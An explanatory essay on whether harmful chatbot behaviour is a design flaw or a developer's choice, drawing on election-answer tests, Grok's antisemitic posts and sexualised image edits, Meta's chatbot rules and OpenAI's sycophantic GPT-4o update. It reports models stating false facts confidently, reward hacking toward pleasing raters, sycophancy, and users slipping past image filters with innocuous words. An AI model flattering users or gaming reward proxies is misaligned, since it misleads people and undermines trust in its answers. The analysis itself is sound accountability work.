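# Whether harmful AI behaviour is a design flaw or a deliberate product of how developers train and reward models

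## How an AI model gets its behaviour, and what counts as deliberate

Some AI chatbots confidently state falsehoods and flatter their users. Some software agents cheat on the tasks people give them, and a few have broken into computers. Engineers don't write these harmful behaviours into the code, because a model learns most of what it does in training. But the developer (the company that trains the model and the people in it) picks the training data, sets the rewards and decides when to release the model. People therefore disagree about whether such behaviour is a design flaw or something the developer chose. The answer affects both who is to blame and how to fix the problem, because engineers can repair a flaw, but a developer tends to keep a behaviour it chose for as long as its reasons for choosing it remain.

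In June 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit that studies online disinformation, collected 2,400 answers about US elections from six chatbots. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as November 4, 2026. Americans voted on November 3, so anyone who relied on those answers would have turned up a day late. The researchers found "false certainty" across all the models, meaning definite answers to questions where the rule was conditional or had recently changed.

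One reaction to harmful AI behaviour is to call it a bug, and developers do so themselves. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) called unwanted political biases in ChatGPT "bugs, not features". Joanne Jang, OpenAI's product lead for model behaviour, spoke to Fox News of "bugs in the behavior" and said the company makes its intentions clear in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should act.

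The other reaction is that the developers built it that way. Plaintiffs argue this about far more serious harms than a wrong date. In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Allan Brooks alleges that ChatGPT drew him into a mental health crisis. His lawyers call the outcome "not a glitch or an unforeseen edge case" but the result of "deliberate design choices". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* quotes an allegation by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died, that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed".

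Both reactions treat AI models like ordinary software, where a bug is a departure from what the programmer intended and a feature is something the programmer wrote. In 2023, OpenAI instead compared training its models to training a dog. The owner of a badly trained dog didn't program it to bite, but did choose which behaviour to reward.

### Where developers shape behaviour

The question "When is Election Day in 2026?" passes through every stage at which a developer has a hand in the answer.

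Pretraining comes first. The developer gathers a very large body of text, and the model learns to predict each next word. A number known as the loss measures how badly a prediction went: it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose a page reads "Election Day 2026 is November 3". A model that put 90 percent on "3" incurs a loss of about 0.1. A model that put 5 percent on it incurs a loss of about 3, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that "3" becomes likelier next time. Nothing in this arithmetic consults a calendar. If the text contains more pages about past elections than about the coming one, the old dates carry weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave 2024 election dates on 15 occasions in the Institute's test and placed the current election cycle in 2025 in 36 answers, though stale search results could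 have had the same effect. (November 4 was Election Day in 2025. That may be where Muse Spark's date came from, but it is a guess.)

After pretraining, a model has learned names, dates and turns of phrase, but not the habit of answering questions. Given only a question, it may continue with another, as if it were writing a page of quiz questions.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. In the process OpenAI described in 2023, human reviewers rated possible answers under written guidelines. The guidelines covered only a few categories, because nobody could foresee every question, and the model generalised from the ratings to everything else. People can't rate every answer produced in training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to score answers by predicting what raters would prefer. The gap between two scores usually determines the predicted chance that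 a rater would pick the higher-scoring answer. That chance is 50 percent when the scores are equal and about 88 percent when they differ by 2. Reinforcement learning then makes the assistant more likely to give high-scoring answers.

Suppose a rater sees two answers side by side. One reads "Election Day is November 4, 2026. Would you like help finding your polling place?" The other reads "I think it is in early November, but please check with your state." The first gives the wrong date, but a rater in a hurry may well prefer it because it is crisp. After enough such choices, the reward model gives points for crispness whether or not the date is right. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants, and here a higher score doesn't mean a more accurate answer. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on flattery in chatbots describes the general pattern, in which a model adapts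 its answers to quirks of the people who judge them and looks better without getting better. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Some developers write long descriptions of what they want their models to be like. Anthropic published one in January 2026, which it calls a constitution and uses to create and grade training data. Writing down an aim does not guarantee that training will achieve it. Anthropic concedes in the constitution that its models may end up with mistaken beliefs or flawed values that nobody meant to train into them.

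Many models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as sums with known answers and code that must pass a test. For the election question, the program would award a point for an answer that matches "November 3". A model can work out that date in steps. Congress set the vote for the Tuesday after the first Monday in November, and November 1, 2026 is a Sunday, so the first Monday is the 2nd and the vote falls on the 3rd. Models that write out such steps get the right answer more often, so training makes the steps more common. Training also encourages guessing if a lucky guess earns the point and "I don't know" earns nothing.

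A model's behaviour also depends on the system around it. A system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places ahead of the user's first message, might give today's date and require a web search for anything about voting. Such settings matter a good deal. In the election test, only a third of the answers without any citation were complete, and de la Fuente and colleagues think the model had probably not searched at all in those cases. Filters can matter as much. According to an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 refused to criticise the ruling party, but the refusals vanished when people downloaded the model and ran it themselves, because they came from a filter added around the model.

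Developers also train several candidate versions of a model, test them and release one. If one version gets more dates right and another pleases more users, someone has to decide which result matters more, and that decision can undo what careful training achieved. The company also judges the product by how many users come back, how long an answer takes and what it costs. Looking up the date of Election Day takes more time and money than guessing it from memory. Anthropic acknowledges a commercial incentive that might affect which traits it brings out in its models, and adds that once a company has decided to build a model, "even inaction is a kind of action."

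Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these stages produced a given behaviour. When the Institute's researchers asked loaded questions about election fraud, 99 percent of Muse Spark's social media citations went to Instagram and Facebook, which Meta owns, and 77 percent of Gemini's went to YouTube, which Google owns. This could be self-dealing, but it could equally be that each company finds its own data easiest to search. Grok never cited X, although its developer, xAI, owns that network. Stages can also interact to produce behaviour from which no one could have expected to profit. In April 2026, according to CSET, two post-training processes compounded each other and left OpenAI's GPT models with an odd fixation on goblins.

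### Rewarding one thing while hoping for another

Managers had trouble with proxies long before AI developers did. Steven Kerr, a management scholar, published a paper in 1975 about organisations that reward one behaviour while hoping for another, and updated the examples in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995). His premise is that people, like rats and monkeys, find out what is rewarded and then do that, often to the near exclusion of everything else.

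His most relevant example is an insurance company that wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately. It measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid policyholders wrote angry letters, but overpaid ones mostly kept quiet. New clerks soon picked up the office rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!" The system produced overpayments that nobody at the company wanted.

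Thumbs-up ratings have the same weakness. Users can see at once that a hedged answer is unsatisfying, but a user who gets a confident, wrong election date is satisfied, rates the answer highly, and learns of the mistake only after finding the polling station closed, if ever.

The comparison is imperfect because a clerk understands what the company hopes for and decides that it isn't worth the trouble. Reinforcement learning makes whatever scored well more likely, whether or not the model understands what anyone hoped for. If anything, the reward therefore explains more of the model's behaviour than of the clerk's. Kerr acknowledges that some people do good work that nobody rewards, in which case the rewarder is "only a fortunate bystander". A developer is lucky in the same way if its model is honest only because the pretraining text was honest, and later training can remove that honesty.

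A gap between what people reward and what they hope for may or may not excuse them, depending on why it exists, and Kerr gives several explanations. Managers like simple numbers and reward what they can see, so professors are promoted for publications and get little for teaching. Sometimes managers put fairness ahead of efficiency. Under the heading of hypocrisy, Kerr also suggests that the rewarder sometimes wanted the behaviour it got, whatever it claimed. *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (Boettger and Greer, 1994) defends the practice on the grounds that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and a reward system that looks inconsistent may be a sensible way to do it. A chatbot company that wants both truthful answers and returning users fits that description. If Boettger and Greer are right, a developer whose rewards don't match its stated aims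 may have chosen the mismatch after weighing both goals, so the mismatch doesn't prove an oversight.

### Four states of mind

The word "deliberate" is too imprecise to capture these differences. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that American legal scholars wrote for state legislatures, distinguishes four states of mind. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that these are ranked from most to least culpable and were meant to replace words like "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning. The examples in the table are invented variations on the election chatbot.

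| State of mind | What the Code requires | A developer in that state |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The result is the person's "conscious object" | Instructs the chatbot to give voters in one party's strongholds the wrong date |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is "practically certain" | Releases the chatbot after its own tests show that 6 percent of answers on voting are wrong |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Hears from a tester that old dates keep turning up, and launches before finding out how often |
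| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk, and isn't | Never tests a single election question before an election |

Recklessness and negligence both require a gross lapse, well beyond an ordinary slip. Under the Code, "intentionally" means the same as "purposely", so by that definition only the developer in the top row misinforms voters intentionally. The Code is criminal law and serves here only for its vocabulary. Civil courts hearing claims over defective products often consider the product more than anyone's state of mind.

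A person causes an effect purposely if they intend it, and knowingly if they only foresee it. In a teaching example from LawShelf, Wilma bombs a plane to kill Fred and Betty, and all one hundred people aboard die. She killed Fred and Betty purposely and the other ninety-eight knowingly, because she was sure the others would die but did not aim to kill them. One way to check whether an effect was intended is to ask if the plan would have worked without it. Wilma's plan would still have worked if the ninety-eight had somehow survived.

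The same check can be applied to a chatbot's confident tone and its errors separately. A correct answer would have served Meta better than "November 4". But if users like the crisp, assured tone and come back for it, Meta might well lose something by removing it. So a developer can intend the confident tone and merely foresee that some answers given in that tone will be wrong.

The category of knowledge is harder to apply when a product has many users. The Institute's researchers marked 6 percent of English answers to ordinary voter questions as inaccurate and another 6 percent as outdated. At a million questions, that would mean 60,000 inaccurate answers, so a developer who has seen the figure can be practically certain of misinforming somebody. By that standard, almost every company with a popular chatbot knowingly does harm, and so does every carmaker. The word "unjustifiable" appears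 in the Code's definition of recklessness but not in its definition of knowledge. For products that millions of people use, then, showing that the developer knew still leaves the question of whether it had a good enough reason to go ahead.

Recklessness and negligence can look identical from outside. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, recounts how the testing organisation ETS used voice recognition software to catch people who sat English tests on behalf of visa applicants. Over three years the software flagged 97 percent of the recordings. Human reviewers still marked more than half of those tests as invalid, and the British government cancelled visas based on these results. ETS was reckless if someone there looked at the 97 percent figure, thought it could not be right and carried on, and at most negligent if nobody looked, but the visa holders' loss was the same in both cases.

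A developer gains little legal protection by skipping a test because it expects a bad result. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware of a high probability that some fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it doesn't. A company's knowledge and intentions are also spread across many people. One team writes the guidelines for raters and another picks the release date, and the engineer who saw the failing test may never have met the executive who set the deadline.

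### Harm by design, AI failures and a case in between

Hoffmann, who works at CSET, has tried to sort real incidents by intention. She distinguishes six mechanisms of harm, half of them intentional. Two of the six match the two reactions to the wrong election date. "Harm by design" covers systems that developers built for a harmful purpose, such as apps that make fake nude pictures of real people. "AI failures" covers errors, malfunctions and biased output that the developer generally didn't expect. In a random sample of 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from press reports, she linked 89 to AI failures, more than to any other mechanism.

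That count is weaker support for the "bug" side than it looks, because its method favours that side. Hoffmann calls intentionality "a spectrum" and places negligence and reckless disregard of foreseeable harm in the middle. Judging such cases requires knowing how the company made its decisions, and outsiders rarely do, so in borderline cases she assumes the harm was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This is a reasonable convention for a database, but it means that when a developer doesn't disclose its decisions, the harm is classed as unintentional by default.

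One of Hoffmann's cases does not fit well into either category. Starbucks introduced software that assigned shifts according to how many customers it predicted for each store. The software saved money, but it also gave workers schedules that kept changing, often at short notice, and weekly hours that varied widely. This was not an AI failure, because nothing malfunctioned, and Starbucks surely did not buy the software to make its staff miserable. Hoffmann classes the case under a third mechanism, "integration harm", in which a working system does damage as a side effect of the setting it enters. But the side effect followed directly from optimising labour costs without accounting for predictable hours, and anyone who read a few weeks of rosters could have seen it. Similarly, when a chatbot flatters users because flattery earns good ratings, its training has succeeded at what the developer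 measured.

### Five questions to put to each case

States of mind are hard to prove. Documents, test results and dates are easier to come by, and they can answer five narrower questions.

1. Did the developer specify the behaviour? System prompts, rater guidelines and published documents such as the Model Spec are the evidence here. A clear yes comes close to proving purpose. Nobody, presumably, specified November 4.

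2. Did training or selection reward it? A behaviour can earn reward that no document mentions, as the insurance clerks' overpayments did. With the election date, any reward probably went to the assured tone.

3. Did the developer know of it, or could it have foreseen it? Internal tests and staff warnings count, and so does published research. That models repeat out-of-date facts was no secret by 2026.

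4. Was there a workable alternative, and what would it have cost? Comparing developers helps. In Arizona no chatbot gave complete and accurate answers more than 70 percent of the time, and the best and worst were only 23 points apart; de la Fuente and colleagues take this as a sign that current information was hard for any of them to find. In Ohio the best reached 83 percent and the worst 30. Some developer had evidently found a better way there, although the researchers asked each question only once and so treat such gaps as rough. What the better way costs, in money, speed or answers that users enjoy less, is usually the harder half of the question.

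5. What did the developer do after discovery? A fix, a warning or a withdrawal fits the claim that the behaviour was a mistake. If the developer leaves it in place, whatever was negligent before discovery becomes at least reckless, provided the risk is serious and there is no good reason to run it. The Institute published its findings in September 2026, and from then until the vote on November 3 anyone at Meta could have read that Muse Spark had the date wrong.

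## Behaviour written into the instructions: Grok and Meta's chatbots

Whether a developer specified a behaviour is the easiest of the five questions to answer when there is a written instruction. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, the developer of Grok, have left unusually good evidence of this kind. Harmful behaviour should be most plainly deliberate when someone has written it into the instructions, yet both companies called what happened a mistake. They may be partly right, because different people with different aims can be responsible for the instruction, the output that follows it and the decision to release the result without a check.

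### An unauthorised change, May 2025

Grok has an account on X and replies when users tag it. For a few hours on May 14, 2025, it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics.

Within two days xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's system prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning. The company said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI added that the change had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, and promised further checks. It did not name the person responsible. When users asked Grok itself, it described an instruction to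 "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real". But *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out that a chatbot's account of its own prompt is unreliable. A chatbot can hallucinate, meaning state a plausible falsehood as fact, about its prompt as easily as about anything else.

In this case someone did give an order, and the output roughly followed it, except that it appeared in replies to questions about baseball. The employee acted with purpose, in the *Model Penal Code*'s sense. The company has a fairly good claim that the behaviour was an accident, since a firm doesn't normally choose what an employee does by evading its controls. But The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had already blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident that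 February. xAI therefore knew from then on that one person could rewrite a public chatbot's instructions without review, and this was still possible three months later.

xAI also put Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Outsiders could now read what the company told its chatbot, and within two months they had reason to.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Over the July 4 weekend, xAI changed Grok's public prompt. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that the company had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On July 8, Grok posted a stream of antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

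xAI apologised, and blamed other lines. Its statement, which The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* quotes, traces the trouble to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, when an update to the software around the bot brought back a set of "deprecated", or retired, instructions. To find the culprits, xAI ran ablations, which means taking lines out of the prompt and watching whether the bad replies stop. Willison (2025) reproduced the result on his blog. xAI held three instructions responsible. Grok was to tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". It was to pick up the tone of the post it was answering and reflect it. And it was to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

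None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler. They could still lead to praise of Hitler because a model treats the system prompt as the start of a text and continues it in whatever way its training has made likely, rather than carrying out each instruction as ordinary software would. "Not afraid to offend people" describes a type of speaker, and any large collection of online text contains many posts by people of that type.

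Each instruction narrows Grok's replies to a kind in which hatred is more common, although none tells it to be hateful. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one online reply in 10,000 is antisemitic. The share might be one in 200 among replies by people who pride themselves on offending the politically correct, and one in two among those people's replies that also match the tone of an antisemitic post above them. Post-training works against this by making refusals more likely. But xAI found that the instruction to be engaging could lead Grok to ignore its "core values", and that the instruction to match the tone made it go along with hateful posts in a thread when it should have refused.

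The tone-matching line also makes the problem easy to miss. It produces friendly replies to friendly posts, so an engineer who tested it on questions about baseball would have seen nothing wrong. Testing it on a few hateful posts, which are common on X, would probably have revealed the problem.

xAI's defence deserves to be put at full strength. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist, antisemitic posts*, the company stressed that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model" and that Grok had received the instructions through an "unintended action". Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that the code was live for 16 hours, after which xAI removed it and restructured the system. If all this is right, nobody at xAI ordered praise of Hitler, and nobody even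 meant the three lines to be live that night. A plan for a provocative chatbot would also have worked better without "MechaHitler", so the antisemitism was no part of the plan.

The accident with the code explains only how the old lines came back. Someone at xAI had written them, and the company presumably used them before retiring them. A few days before the accident, xAI also deliberately added a line prescribing much the same attitude. The company doesn't list that line among the causes, but outsiders have only its account to go on. So xAI chose the provocative manner, but it didn't want the antisemitism and hadn't tested for it, even after two bad prompt changes in five months.

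On July 8 xAI announced that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). The wording suggests that Grok's earlier replies had gone out with no such filter, or with one that didn't work.

### Sexualised images of real people

The next scandal involved harmful pictures, which this time users had asked for. The fullest chronology is in the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026); PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses. In July 2025 xAI gave Grok a new image model that was better at keeping a person's face recognisable while changing the rest of the picture. On December 23 and 24 it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those of other users. People were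 soon using Grok to undress women and children in pictures.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between December 29 and January 8, including more than 23,000 of children. One press estimate was 1.8 million, and the Commissioner took no position on the number. AI Forensics, another non-profit, examined over 20,000 Grok images from the week after Christmas and found that more than half showed people wearing very little, so making such images was a main use of the tool, at least in that sample.

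Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on November 23, 2026. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) quotes the instructions that Virginia objects to. According to the state, Grok's published prompt included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply a minor, and it put few limits on sexual content. The company also advertised a "spicy mode". Virginia argues that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature" for these companies.

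Both of the quoted instructions could have been written for innocent reasons. A chatbot that suspects everyone will refuse novelists and nurses, and grown women do call themselves girls. But the harm from wrongly assuming good intent depends on what the tool can do. That harm is usually small in a conversation about a crime novel. When the tool edits a photograph of a stranger, the person harmed is the stranger, who isn't part of the conversation.

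xAI and X told the Commissioner that they never had any intention of generating such images. xAI's rules for users banned pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualisation of children. Its filters looked for words such as "child", and what the companies call "adversarial users" got past the safeguards with innocuous-looking words like "paint" and "floss". On this account the person who types the request is responsible for the result. xAI has acted on that view in court: in July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man over images he had allegedly made with Grok, the first such case, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. The company, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, has brought at least two more. This is a better defence than the one it had in July 2025. Somebody did order the worst outputs this time, and it was the users.

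The defence is weaker on what xAI expected. In its own privacy assessment, xAI noted that people might use Grok to make photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but it rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes (fake images of real people) as a "low" risk. One safeguard it relied on was a limit on requests from users who were not logged in. The Commissioner found that xAI had not considered that large numbers of users might generate such deepfakes. xAI also skipped a separate assessment of the @grok account because it considered the account just another way to reach existing features, although @grok posts its pictures directly in public threads. X had assessed only the older image model and did not add the new one to its assessment until March 2026.

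These assessments, though poor, help xAI a little, because a developer that honestly believes a risk is low may be negligent but isn't reckless. But Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports under that law assessed Grok, and that Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, for a product with tens of millions of monthly users. In her view the guardrails "were not missing by accident". The staffing figure suggests that safety was a low priority, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted these particular images.

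The companies' response once they knew of the problem is harder to excuse. They say they learned of it on December 28. That day the @grok account posted an apology for a picture of two girls it estimated were aged 12 to 16. The companies began finding and removing offending posts, but xAI did not block requests for such images to @grok until January 8, or in the other versions of Grok until January 14. Every image in the Center's estimate therefore dates from after the company knew. Better filters take time to build, but xAI could have switched off image editing in the meantime.

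On January 8 xAI also restricted @grok's image tools to paying subscribers, which in Virginia's words "simply made that generation profitable". RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* describes a further measure, a block on generating such images in countries where they are illegal. The same block could work in other countries, so where to apply it was a decision about law and business.

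By mid-January, the share of AI Forensics' sample showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from over half to about a tenth. The paywall or the end of a fad may explain some of the drop. Still, a large reduction was evidently possible within weeks, and the Commissioner concluded that the companies could have built in robust safeguards before launch at comparable cost.

### What courts and regulators have done about Grok

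A court in Amsterdam issued the only binding order among the main European and Canadian cases. xAI argued there that it could not stop all abuse of its tools and should not be penalised for the actions of malicious users. According to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI-generated undressing images* (2026), the campaign group Offlimits responded by demonstrating on March 9, 2026 that Grok still undressed people without their consent, two months after xAI had tightened its safeguards. On March 26 the court banned the companies from producing or distributing such images of Dutch residents who had not explicitly consented. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the ruling, X may not offer Grok on its platform as long as people can exploit it to make illicit content, and the penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. The order depends on what Grok can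 still do, so a sincere wish to prevent abuse is not a defence.

The Canadian Commissioner reached a similar view in June. He rejected the argument that users alone were responsible, because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and made "informed decisions" about how to release it. He recommended that they suspend the image model until they could show their safeguards worked. They refused, but agreed to outside audits and regular monitoring. X reported that its measures had cut violations by about half, and the Commissioner replied that the original number of violations was unclear. He recorded the complaint as well-founded and unresolved, but he has no power to order changes or impose fines (Reuters, *Musk’s Grok accused of violating Canadian privacy laws on deepfakes*, 2026).

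Two larger cases are still open. The British regulator Ofcom began investigating X on January 12 and narrowed its inquiry in October to X's duties on illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It has not yet issued a provisional finding, but it could fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. The European Commission opened its own case on January 26. One issue is whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment before adding Grok's features to the platform, as the law requires (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle reported on December 3 that the EU's new ban on AI "nudification" tools was taking effect that week, with the Commission's case still undecided.

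In June 2026, months after the January fixes, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform.

### Meta's rules for conversations with children

Meta's rules permitted harmful behaviour more clearly than any of Grok's written instructions did, but there is less public evidence of how Meta's chatbots behaved as a result. In August 2025 Reuters obtained an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour when they built and trained the company's chatbots, according to Dawn's version of the story, *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*. Rules like these affect a model earlier than a system prompt does, because people apply them when rating answers in post-training.

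The document allowed chatbots to flirt with children and engage them in romantic roleplay. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* gives two of its examples: a chatbot might call an eight-year-old a "work of art", or describe the child's body as a "treasure". The document also allowed chatbots to produce false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document.

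Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romance after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called such content "inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta should never have allowed it.

This has some merit. Rules about what is acceptable mark an outer limit, and nobody has produced an order telling the chatbots to flirt with children. People also sign long documents without reading every passage, and with so many departments signing this one, each could have assumed that another had checked. The approval may therefore have been due to inattention. But the example of the eight-year-old was written deliberately, because somebody had to choose the age and compose the compliment. The document was also itself a policy, so "inconsistent with our policies" can only mean that Meta had another rule that contradicted it.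 In that case, the chatbots' behaviour depended on which rule the people training them used.

Court documents from January 2026, filed in the New Mexico attorney general's lawsuit against Meta, concern a different decision, whether to let minors use the company's AI companions. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports from the filings that Mark Zuckerberg approved access after safety staff warned that the companions were capable of sexual interactions. In March 2024 two employees discussed work on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be allowed to use. One wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls to switch the chatbots off, but that the AI division's managers had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. DZRH's article of the same title, which quotes the exchange, adds that Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy,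 thought the company's approach to sexualised companions was unwise.

Stone replied that the same documents show Zuckerberg directing that "explicit AIs shouldn't be available to younger users". Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes a statement in which Meta also accused New Mexico of "cherry picking". The complaint has some merit, since a plaintiff chose which documents to highlight, and the employee's remark about Zuckerberg is second-hand.

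Both sides' readings can be true, however. Zuckerberg may have forbidden explicit conversations with minors and also rejected the control that would have let parents prevent them. If so, he did not want the worst outputs, but he relied on the chatbots to keep romance with teenagers from ever becoming explicit, even though his own safety staff had warned him about that risk. If the warnings reached him in the form the filings describe, releasing the product on those terms was at least reckless.

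Meta's later changes show that it had an alternative. After the Reuters report, it restricted its chatbots from discussing romance or self-harm with teenagers. Its own staff had asked for an off switch at least 17 months earlier.

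## Flattery in ChatGPT: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Somebody had written the harmful behaviour, or something close to it, into the instructions for Grok and Meta's chatbots. OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT discouraged flattery, but in April 2025 the company released a version that flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Nobody had ordered the flattery, which came out of training, probably in part from a new reward for answers that users liked.

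### The update and its withdrawal

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated it. Engineers test many small changes to post-training separately, then combine the promising ones in a new candidate model. During reinforcement learning, the candidate writes answers, and several reward signals score them on correctness, safety, fit with the Model Spec and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour.

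The April candidate combined changes to memory, fresher data and a new reward signal taken from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". (Sycophancy is the researchers' word for telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their own interests.)

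Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which are fixed sets of questions, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The company gave more weight to the good test results than to the experts' concerns and released the update, which it now says was "the wrong call".

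OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI says the model also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt to reduce this behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. It published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29, attributing the problem to too much focus on "short-term feedback". It published a fuller account on May 2.

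Seven months later the New York Times published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It adds three things to the company's version. First, according to four employees, a candidate known internally as HH stood out from the others in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things an A/B test measures, but it doesn't say that they counted in this decision.

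The second is about the warning. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy because HH validated users in over-the-top language and went too far to keep them talking. These accounts could both be true if the team's concerns never reached the formal test results.

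The version OpenAI restored in place of the April update, a March update called GG, also flattered people. OpenAI described it as "more balanced", but its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted on X that more than one recent update had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". The company kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, some of which have led to lawsuits. It is hard to say how many of these crises the flattery caused.

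### How approval turns into flattery

As with the wrong election date, users can rate only what they can see. Someone who asks about a soggy cereal café can't check ChatGPT's forecast because the café doesn't exist, so a thumbs-up mostly reflects how pleasant the answer was to read.

Most agreement in such data is appropriate, because people are often right and a good answer agrees with them when they are. A model trained on the ratings learns that agreement tends to be rewarded, and it can end up agreeing with people who are wrong.

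Mixing several rewards can hide the problem for a while. In an invented example, the primary signal gives a frank answer 3 points and a flattering one 2, while the thumbs signal gives them 1 and 4. If the thumbs signal has 20 percent of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, by 2.6 to 2.4. At 30 percent, the flattering answer leads by the same margin, although nobody has lowered the score for honesty or explicitly rewarded flattery. Reinforcement learning repeats such comparisons over very many answers, so even a small advantage can make flattery a habit.

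Anthropic researchers had already tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for this effect in 2023 (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*). The assistants gave more positive comments on poems, arguments and maths solutions when the user claimed to like the work or to have written it. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent. The assistants also repeated users' mistakes. If a user attributed a John Donne poem to another poet, they discussed it as that poet's work, although they could name Donne when asked who wrote it.

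To find out why, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers from a set of human ratings that Anthropic used in training. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then predicted the rater's choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

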